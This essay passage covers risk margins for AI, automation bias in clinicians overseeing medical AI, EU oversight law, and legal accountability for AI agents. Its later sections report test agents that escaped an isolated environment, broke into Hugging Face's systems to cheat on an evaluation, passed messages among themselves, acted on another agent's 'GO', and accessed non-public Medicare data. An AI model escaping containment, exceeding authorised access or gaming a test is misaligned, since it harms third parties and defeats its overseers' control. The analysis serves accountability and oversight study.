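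Scale is a better reason for caution. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some humans also have enormous reach, such as the judges of a supreme court, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. They are right, but they overlook how uncertain the evidence is before a system is released. Suppose 500 hospitals each see 100 lung tumours a year. Radiologists miss 4% of them, or 2,000, and tests suggest that a new system would miss 3%, or 1,500. If the tests were unrepresentative and the true rate is 6%, the system will miss 3,000. Hospitals can misjudge individual radiologists just as badly, but some will overrate theirs and others will underrate theirs, so the mistakes partly cancel out. If every hospital uses the same system, they will all overrate it. A regulator should therefore want a margin of safety at the start, which can shrink as evidence comes in.

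Another argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that the public never agreed to the risk, but pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. A human driver does share the physical danger, while a robotaxi company's directors may not. That is a good reason to make the company pay for accidents and to inspect it closely, but a weaker reason to require its cars to be ten times safer than human drivers before they may carry anyone.

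The argument is stronger when the risk moves from some people to others. If software misses 20 tumours where radiologists would have missed 40, it may have found 30 of those 40 and missed 10 others that radiologists would have caught. If nobody can tell in advance who those 10 patients will be, everyone has reason to prefer the software. But if they are an identifiable group, such as patients scanned on an older machine, they face a greater risk so that others can be safer, and better average accuracy would not protect them.

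Setting the bar too low can also lead to more deaths in the long run. A single terrible crash may end a programme that would have become much safer than human driving, as happened to Cruise. But developers can often improve their systems after release. Several people in the British workshops expected the standard to rise with time, but a driver in Leicester feared that companies would impress everyone at first and that things would then "start getting diluted over the years". A regulator could address that worry by requiring a moderate safety margin before release and steady improvement afterwards, with the power to withdraw permission. Fewer people would be hurt in the meantime than if the regulator waited for a larger margin.

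## Whether a human supervisor can catch a machine's errors

A regulator that is unsure how often a system will fail can require a person to check its outputs, as professionals have long done for beginners. A consultant radiologist who reads over a trainee's reports catches many of the mistakes, and the trainee gets better. It is less clear that she could catch software's mistakes or help it improve.

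### Why supervising a trainee works

A consultant usually knows more than the trainee she supervises, so when they disagree she is more likely to be right. We can't assume the same of a doctor supervising an AI system. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 for written cases and others conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) later tested 70 clinicians. Working with AI improved their diagnoses, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the combination did not clearly beat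 the AI alone.

A supervisor who is less accurate than the system can still be useful if she catches some of its mistakes. But she needs a way to tell when to overrule it, and she can no longer rely on seniority to decide that.

A consultant supervising a trainee checks every scan for the first few weeks, then only a sample. She can generalise from the sample because a trainee who reads one scanner's images well will usually cope with another's. Software may do well on one scanner and badly on the next. If a fault affects 1 scan in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of the affected scans. But software doesn't vary from day to day as a trainee does, so a sample of its work stays informative until the developer updates the system or the hospital's patients change.

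Trainees also show when they are unsure. They hesitate, ask for a second opinion or write "probably a blood vessel", and the consultant looks at those scans first. A scan reader that reports only "clear" gives her no such signal. A confidence score could provide one if errors are more common when scores are low. Uncertainty is harder to spot in a language model's answers, because a wrong diagnosis can sound as confident as a right one.

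A trainee remembers being corrected and worries that mistakes will hurt her job reference. Software with locked settings will make the same mistake again, so a consultant's correction protects only the current patient unless the consultant reports the error and the developer acts on the report.

### How much one person can check

Suppose software produces 1,000 reports in an eight-hour day and one radiologist has to approve them all. She has about 29 seconds for each. If 1% of the reports are wrong and she catches half of those, five wrong reports go out every day with her approval. If she spent two minutes on each report, she would get through only 240, and the hospital would need four more radiologists to keep up.

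She could instead check some of the reports properly and leave the rest unchecked. In the table, she is assumed to catch 90% of errors when she spends two minutes on a report.

| How she spends the day | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 reports, 29 seconds each | 5 | 5 |
| A random 240, two minutes each | About 2 | About 8 |
| The 240 with the lowest confidence scores, two minutes each | About 7 | About 3 |

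Reading a random quarter of the reports carefully is worse than skimming all of them. Reading the quarter with the lowest scores is best, but the last row also assumes that this quarter contains eight of the ten errors. If the software gives most of its errors high scores, nobody will read the reports that contain them.

The radiologist also makes mistakes. If she skims all 1,000 reports and wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct ones, she adds about ten errors while removing five, leaving about 15 wrong reports instead of ten. That may still be worthwhile for lung scans, since an unnecessary second scan usually does less harm than a missed tumour. But as the software improves, she has fewer errors to find, and her own mistakes matter more.

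### What doctors do with wrong advice

These sums apply to a radiologist who judges every scan for herself, which automation bias makes unlikely. In the best-known measurement of this bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category on the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

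| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

The drop probably overstates the harm. It is measured against cases with correct suggestions, which presumably helped, so the radiologists might have scored less than 80% reading alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the study didn't involve a real product and warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The share of wrong suggestions, 12 in 40, was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate, which could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists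 who see a wrong suggestion in three cases out of ten have more reason to be suspicious than those who see one in a hundred.

People also defer to wrong advice from humans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A consultant who reads her trainee's confident conclusion before looking at the scan may make the same error, so part of the problem is that reviewers see an answer before forming their own.

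Newer trials use language models, and their participants had more time than any radiologist with 1,000 reports to approve. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases, or more than 12 minutes per case, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

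The doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points, even though the doctors had taken the course and were free to ignore the advice. That figure averages all six cases, but only three contained an error. If the other three were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases with errors.

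### When the supervisor would have been wrong anyway

A doctor may give the same wrong answer as the software without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tried to distinguish deference from independent error by running the AI in the background even when doctors could not see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The 17-point difference suggests deference, but in a study this small it could be chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

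A larger trial with pathologists supports this. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the same pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, a more realistic error rate than in the mammography experiment. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. Without the AI, the pathologists had been right in 12 of those 93 observations and wrong in the other 81.

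Pathologists reached the right answer in at most 27 of the 120 cases where the AI failed. The number was low mostly because cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the pathologists, which has nothing to do with automation bias. Training pathologists to be more sceptical would not have corrected the 81 diagnoses where their own answer was also wrong.

Deference still matters when the supervisor would have been right alone. The pathologists had got at most 39 of the 120 cases right on their own, and they gave up the right answer in 12 of those, or at least 31%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate among 46 doctors working in dermatology, who answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, the doctor abandoned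 the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%.

Most of those doctors did better with the AI. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the AI's answers led them to correct 110 mistakes and change 23 correct answers to wrong ones. The system was a good adviser, but these gains don't show that the doctors were good supervisors, because a supervisor has to be right when the system is wrong.

Experience seems to help more with some errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed at harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. An expert can look at a false mark and see that the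 marked feature is harmless, but has to search the whole scan to find a tumour the AI missed.

Giving reviewers more time, without changing anything else, may not make them much less likely to follow a bad suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below a threshold. Across 560 AI-assisted judgements, the AI led them to correct 29 mistakes but to overturn 38 correct answers. Hurrying them did not make them overturn correct answers more often, but it seemed to leave their estimates further from the truth. The numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

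### Changes in design that help

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Later experiments have tested safeguards similar to the first two.

Explanations have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats:

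| Format | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A single diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25 to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 30% |

The list of five did worst, although it resembles what medical schools teach. Perhaps a list looks as though somebody has already considered the alternatives.

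Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone, and Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped them notice errors. The table gives little support for this, because these radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases, against 75% when it gave only an answer), so some of the gain may come from better advice. The advantage remained after one statistical correction for this difference, but the team found no significant effect when it kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong.

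Citations can make a supervisor less likely to catch an AI's error. In the dermatology experiment, doctors who thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a source did support it, they kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources more favorably. But a citation looks like independent evidence, even when the AI selected it, as it did here.

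The clearest success came from warning doctors about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases, again with planted errors in three of the AI's recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true benefit could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The score doesn't measure how many planted errors the doctors caught. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so the lights will be least reliable on cases that all the models tend to get wrong.

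These results make sense if a reviewer needs information from outside the system she is checking. A longer explanation from that system gives her more to read but no new reason to doubt it, whereas the traffic light helped reviewers see where to focus.

A hospital could get a more independent check by having the radiologist read the scan before she sees the software's result. The dermatology experiment used this order, and the doctors still abandoned a third of the correct answers that the AI contradicted. A stricter arrangement would lock in both readings and send disagreements to a second radiologist, who would see both without knowing which came from the software. This should catch more errors, but the hospital would have to pay for a full human reading of every scan.

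### Whether supervisors keep their skill

A radiologist can judge scans independently only if she stays good at reading them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs that doctors' skills had declined at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The date of the examination determined whether the software was switched on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

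Doctors had found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed over those months. Patients in the later period were a little younger, for example, although the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. Three months also seems a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have grown used to waiting for the marker and searched less carefully when it was off. The question is still open, since *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, finds a "reassuring signal" in another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues.

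Even if the decline is real, patients may still benefit overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic that always runs the software gets that benefit and seldom suffers the 6-point loss. But the loss still matters for supervision, because a supervisor is there to catch the cases that the software misses. A hospital that wants real supervision would have to have its doctors work regularly without AI, and the patients they saw at those times would lose the software's help.

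### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Many medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction
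- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

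These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date would probably apply to a scan reader sold as a medical device.

Article 14 is right to address automation bias, but making overseers aware of it is a weak remedy. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to question AI output, and they still followed bad advice. The article also sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. A hospital that gave its radiologist 29 seconds per report could show an inspector that she was trained, knew about automation bias and had an override button. The best argument against the hospital would be that the law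 requires effective oversight and the hospital had never checked whether her oversight was effective.

### Whether the rules legitimise systems that nobody can oversee

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Rules that rely on oversight anyway do harm, in his view, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about its algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person gets the blame when something goes wrong, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

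Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, reaches a similar conclusion about private companies. She lists three reasons for putting a person into an automated process: the system needs an operator, somebody should step in when it malfunctions, or the company wants someone else to absorb the liability. A person put there to absorb liability can appear to be there to step in. She complains that people have become "the safety in otherwise unsafe systems", usually without knowing how those systems can fail. She would move liability to the people outside the loop, who design and test the system.

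Many people still want to keep a doctor involved. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, oppose fully automated systems in medicine because they think only humans can be responsible for a decision. Patients may care about having a human who is responsible, but this argument would hold even if the doctor never caught an error, so it doesn't show that a doctor's involvement makes patients safer.

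Defenders of human oversight reply that Green's evidence counts only against bad oversight. They argue that a reviewer can catch errors if she has enough time, the authority to overrule the system, and independent information, and if someone has measured how often she catches them. The experiments support this only in part. Qazi's doctors had time and authority, but these were not enough. Independent information looks more promising. The traffic light supplied it, and it makes checking legal citations effective, because a lawyer can look up the case in a database that the chatbot did not write. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

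Measured detection rates are the most important item on the list and the one that organisations can most easily neglect. Green's proposal comes close to requiring them. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would make it justify the use and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and he would give the public a chance to object. The two sides then disagree mainly about what happens when there is no evidence. Green would keep the system out of use, while a rule such as Article 14 may allow it because the reviewers are trained and have an override button. Green's position is stronger, at least for systems that depend on a reviewer to be safe. If a system is safer than people even with nobody checking, its owner should justify it by its error rate rather than by the presence of a reviewer.

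### Which kinds of supervision carry over

Quickly approving every output is the practice that most resembles supervising a trainee, but it works least well with machines. It does work when each output can be checked quickly against an outside source, as citations can. For scans, it gives the patient little protection and exposes the radiologist to blame.

The practice of testing reviewers carries over well from human professionals to AI. A hospital that uses software to read scans could slip 50 old scans with known tumours into the queue of the radiologist who checks the software's reports, each with a false "clear" report attached. If she flags 25 of them, she catches about half of such errors, give or take 14 percentage points. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of fake weapons. The hospital would have to remove the planted scans before they reached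 anyone's medical record, and the tumours should be about as hard to see as the ones the software misses.

Spot checks used on human professionals need some changes to work on software. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, three of the 9,903 "clear" results were wrong, and a random check of 500 would most likely find none of them. The hospital would learn more by reviewing what the software had reported on earlier scans of patients who later turned out to have lung cancer. That method is slow, but it focuses on the results most likely to be wrong, and a dozen misses may be enough to reveal a pattern.

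The radiologist can then read the kinds of scan on which the software tends to fail, and any with doubtful scores, before seeing its result. A consultant does much the same with a trainee who is weak on one kind of case, but can stop once the trainee improves. The software's weakness lasts until the developer retrains it, so the hospital also needs someone with the authority to switch it off for those scans, and enough radiologists on duty to read them without it.

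## Who answers when an AI agent acts unwatched

A hospital can have a radiologist review its software's output before it affects a patient. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many actions without anyone approving each one, often has no such reviewer. It may take thousands of steps overnight, and people find out what it did afterward, from the logs or from whoever it harmed.

Companies often hire security testers to try to break into their computers, under a contract that lists the systems they may attack. A tester who broke into another company's systems could face prosecution, even if she only wanted to finish the job. In the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI did roughly the same thing, though no person had intended it.

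### Two breaches and who answered for them

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out, and from the 11th they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI described these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

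Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered the same events a few days later through a security alert, and admitted its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

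Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to, and leaving messages for other agents. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its agents' reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

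The other breach happened earlier, on 18 June, when an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while searching for answers during an evaluation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model did not access personal health records.

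| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | From 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned what had happened | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell people early, "even with partial information", and that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also said the company would support a legal duty to report breaches. The government has set up a task force to investigate.

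OpenAI, the developer, answered for both breaches, and nobody had to argue about whether it was the right party. But it largely decided how to answer. It chose what to publish about its own failures, which executive to send to Sydney, and when to tell a government that OpenAI's agents had been in a government system 12 weeks before. Outside researchers did investigate the Hugging Face breach. Neither breach had yet led to a court ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law.

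### Whose intent counts

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. An intruder can be guilty of causing damage recklessly, without having meant to cause it, but the intrusion itself must still be intentional. British law also requires that the intruder meant to get access and knew it was unauthorised, as does Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data.

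These laws work well enough when a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank. He intends the break-in, and the agent is his means of doing it, much as if he had sent a child through a window. The OpenAI cases are harder because the staff who started the tests intended the agents to attack only the practice targets.

Prosecutors could look to the company instead. An American company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule doesn't help prosecutors if no employee committed a crime. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of a bank had known. A prosecutor might try this with OpenAI, since one team knew in May that agents were getting onto the internet and others knew that the July tests were about hacking. But this combined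 knowledge amounts to an awareness of risk, which would support a claim that OpenAI was careless, and perhaps reckless, without showing that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

Australia's federal criminal code goes further than most by allowing a court to find that a company had the necessary intent because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But the code still requires an "employee, agent or officer" of the company to carry out the forbidden act. Its drafters were presumably thinking of human agents. A prosecutor could argue that "agent" now covers software, but a court would probably be reluctant to stretch a criminal statute that far.

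No country's courts treat an AI agent as a person who can commit a crime. Courts also haven't decided whose intent counts when one breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter.

### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

An American appeals court came close to addressing this question in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity let the assistant shop there anyway, and declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in November 2025 and won an order in March 2026 that kept the assistant out.

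The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. When a user asks for a product, the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next, but the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

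The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including in tort claims for compensation. The case had not gone to trial, so the court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win.

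The Perplexity ruling fits the OpenAI breaches badly. An Amazon customer who asks the assistant to buy something knows roughly where it will go, but nobody asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face. If the agents were tools, their user was OpenAI, which was running them on its own systems for its own purposes. The court's reasoning could therefore make it easier to find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. A court would still have to find that OpenAI did so "intentionally", a requirement that didn't decide Perplexity's case because the court held that Perplexity had not accessed anything.

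The ruling may also be less secure than it looks. The Ninth Circuit left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Less than two weeks later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The decision depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon directly. If a trial showed that they sometimes do, Perplexity would lose its best argument. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

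Eric Goldman, a law professor who publishes the blog McCarthy wrote on, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's customers. If they are the ones who accessed Amazon, perhaps Amazon can sue them. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service for users. In September Amazon relied on those terms to block Meta's assistant, Muse. Shoppers who had sent Muse to the site saw a warning that unauthorised agents violated conditions they had agreed to. A customer who wanted cheaper batteries has probably not read those conditions, and would be surprised to learn that she is legally responsible for what the assistant does.

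### What the agents wrote

OpenAI's agents write out their reasoning as they work, and some of it looks incriminating. During the attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope, but that they served the goal. If a human tester had written that in her notebook, a prosecutor would need little other evidence of her intent. A reader could easily take the agent's words for the intent that the hacking laws require.

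But a model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its behaviour, as Anthropic's experiment with hints showed. The agents' writings also conflicted. Some agents called the attack unethical and took no part in it. If these texts were evidence of a mind, some of the many copies of much the same software would have had guilty minds and others innocent ones, all on the same afternoon. Another agent wrote that it should not do harm outside its task, and paused. It carried on after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A person who honestly believed she had permission might have a defence under British or Australian law, but it isn't clear that "believed" means anything when applied to an AI agent.

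Even if an agent intended something, it would not follow that any person did. The monitoring software was off, so apparently nobody at OpenAI was reading these messages as the agents wrote them. Convicting an engineer because of them would punish her for a state of mind that she never had and did not know about. Ordinary users would be at risk too. If a man asked an agent to find him a cheap flight and it got into a part of the airline's system that is closed to the public, a court that inferred his intent from the agent's actions could convict him even though he had asked only for a flight. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about Amazon's case, and relied partly on the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

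The logs are much better evidence of what people knew afterwards. Since August 2026 at the latest, OpenAI's managers have known that its agents can break out of a test and attack a stranger. Suppose a manager ran the same test again in an equally weak environment and left the monitoring off to avoid finding out what happened. American courts sometimes treat such deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the New York judge in the Flycatcher case reasoned similarly about the lawyer who avoided checking his citations. The prosecutor would then be relying on a human's decision.

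### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging an AI program's behaviour by objective standards rather than looking for intent in the software. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program would answer for the result. Ayres and Balkin accept that current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. If liability depended on intent, a company could escape it by giving the work to a program.

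The law can already impose a duty of reasonable care or strict liability. It can also presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, regardless of what they actually intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an artificial one should not lower the standard a company must meet.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. An American politician who sues a newspaper over a false story has to show that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule exists so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop people from discussing public affairs. A chatbot has no such fear and no freedom of its own to protect, so they would compare a false statement by a chatbot to an injury from a badly designed product. Courts could then ask what each company in the supply chain should have done to reduce the risk.

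Ayres and Balkin's approach seems right for compensation. Hugging Face's losses are the same whether or not an agent meant to cause them, and a court could ask whether OpenAI had contained and monitored its agents with reasonable care, though negligence law limits recovery for purely financial losses. The approach would also cover the Medicare breach, and calling that breach "accidental", as Kwon did, would not be a complete defense.

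A presumption of intent works less well for crimes, because it is much harder to justify when the penalty is prison than when it is money. The US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell a criminal jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because the prosecution has to prove intent. English law has had a similar rule since 1967, under which jurors may consider how foreseeable the result was but don't have to infer that the defendant intended it. Most of what Ayres and Balkin want could be done without criminal law, though, and the people most affected by the two breaches may care more about repairs, warnings and compensation than about convicting someone.

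### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks that medieval English law offers a way to sort agents by who can answer for them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes the "canine agentic framework" of Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. Medieval dogs were working animals and could be very dangerous, so the law distinguished ordinary dogs from dangerous ones with owners, and both from foxes and wolves. The group classifies AI systems by how much harm they could do and whether some person or organisation can be held accountable for them:

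| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives wrong advice to businesses | Fox: a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to see first | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents, with no one in control |

The Harvard group compares AI agents to animals, based on how risky they are and whether they have owners. Low-risk agents with owners are like Pomeranians, whose owners correct their mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. High-risk agents with owners are like pit bulls, whose owners face closer regulation. Low-risk agents without owners are like foxes, which society mostly tolerates, though someone who deliberately released a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still be liable. High-risk agents without owners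 are like wolves, which medieval communities killed. The group doesn't necessarily want to destroy these agents, but would have governments keep them away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags" that state who owns an agent and what it has permission to do.

In July, Hugging Face knew for days that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. If the agent had carried a tag, the company might have known immediately. But an agent that is breaking its rules may also remove or forge its tag, so websites would need a way to check tags and refuse agents without them. Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant suggests that some companies would also need to be forced to use tags.

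Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong, because OpenAI owned the agents throughout, and had traced them and admitted responsibility within about ten days. The agents were more like pit bulls that had escaped from the yard. A company whose agents escape has an interest in calling them wild, and if losing control of an agent made it ownerless, companies could avoid responsibility by being careless.

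Another rule from dog law fits the case. Under the old common law, an owner who knew that his dog was dangerous had to pay if it bit someone, even if he had been careful. An owner who didn't know was less likely to have to pay, which is why people say that every dog gets one free bite. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents getting onto the internet, so the same rule applied to agents would make the company pay for what happened in July, however good its precautions were. The rule would also give companies a reason not to look too closely at how their agents behave, unless courts treated them as knowing what a proper check would have revealed.

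### Sanctions on the agent itself

Some agents may have no owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. A lawyer would find no person to sue.

Leibo and colleagues point out that maritime law solved a similar problem. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind several shell companies, so the law lets the victim sue the ship itself, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The authorities arrest it in port, and if the owner does not defend the case and settle the claim, the court can sell the ship to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues would treat an AI agent the same way, letting a court seize its money or order the "arrest" of its software. They regard legal personhood as a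 bundle of rights and duties that can be separated, so an agent could face sanctions without also gaining the right to vote.

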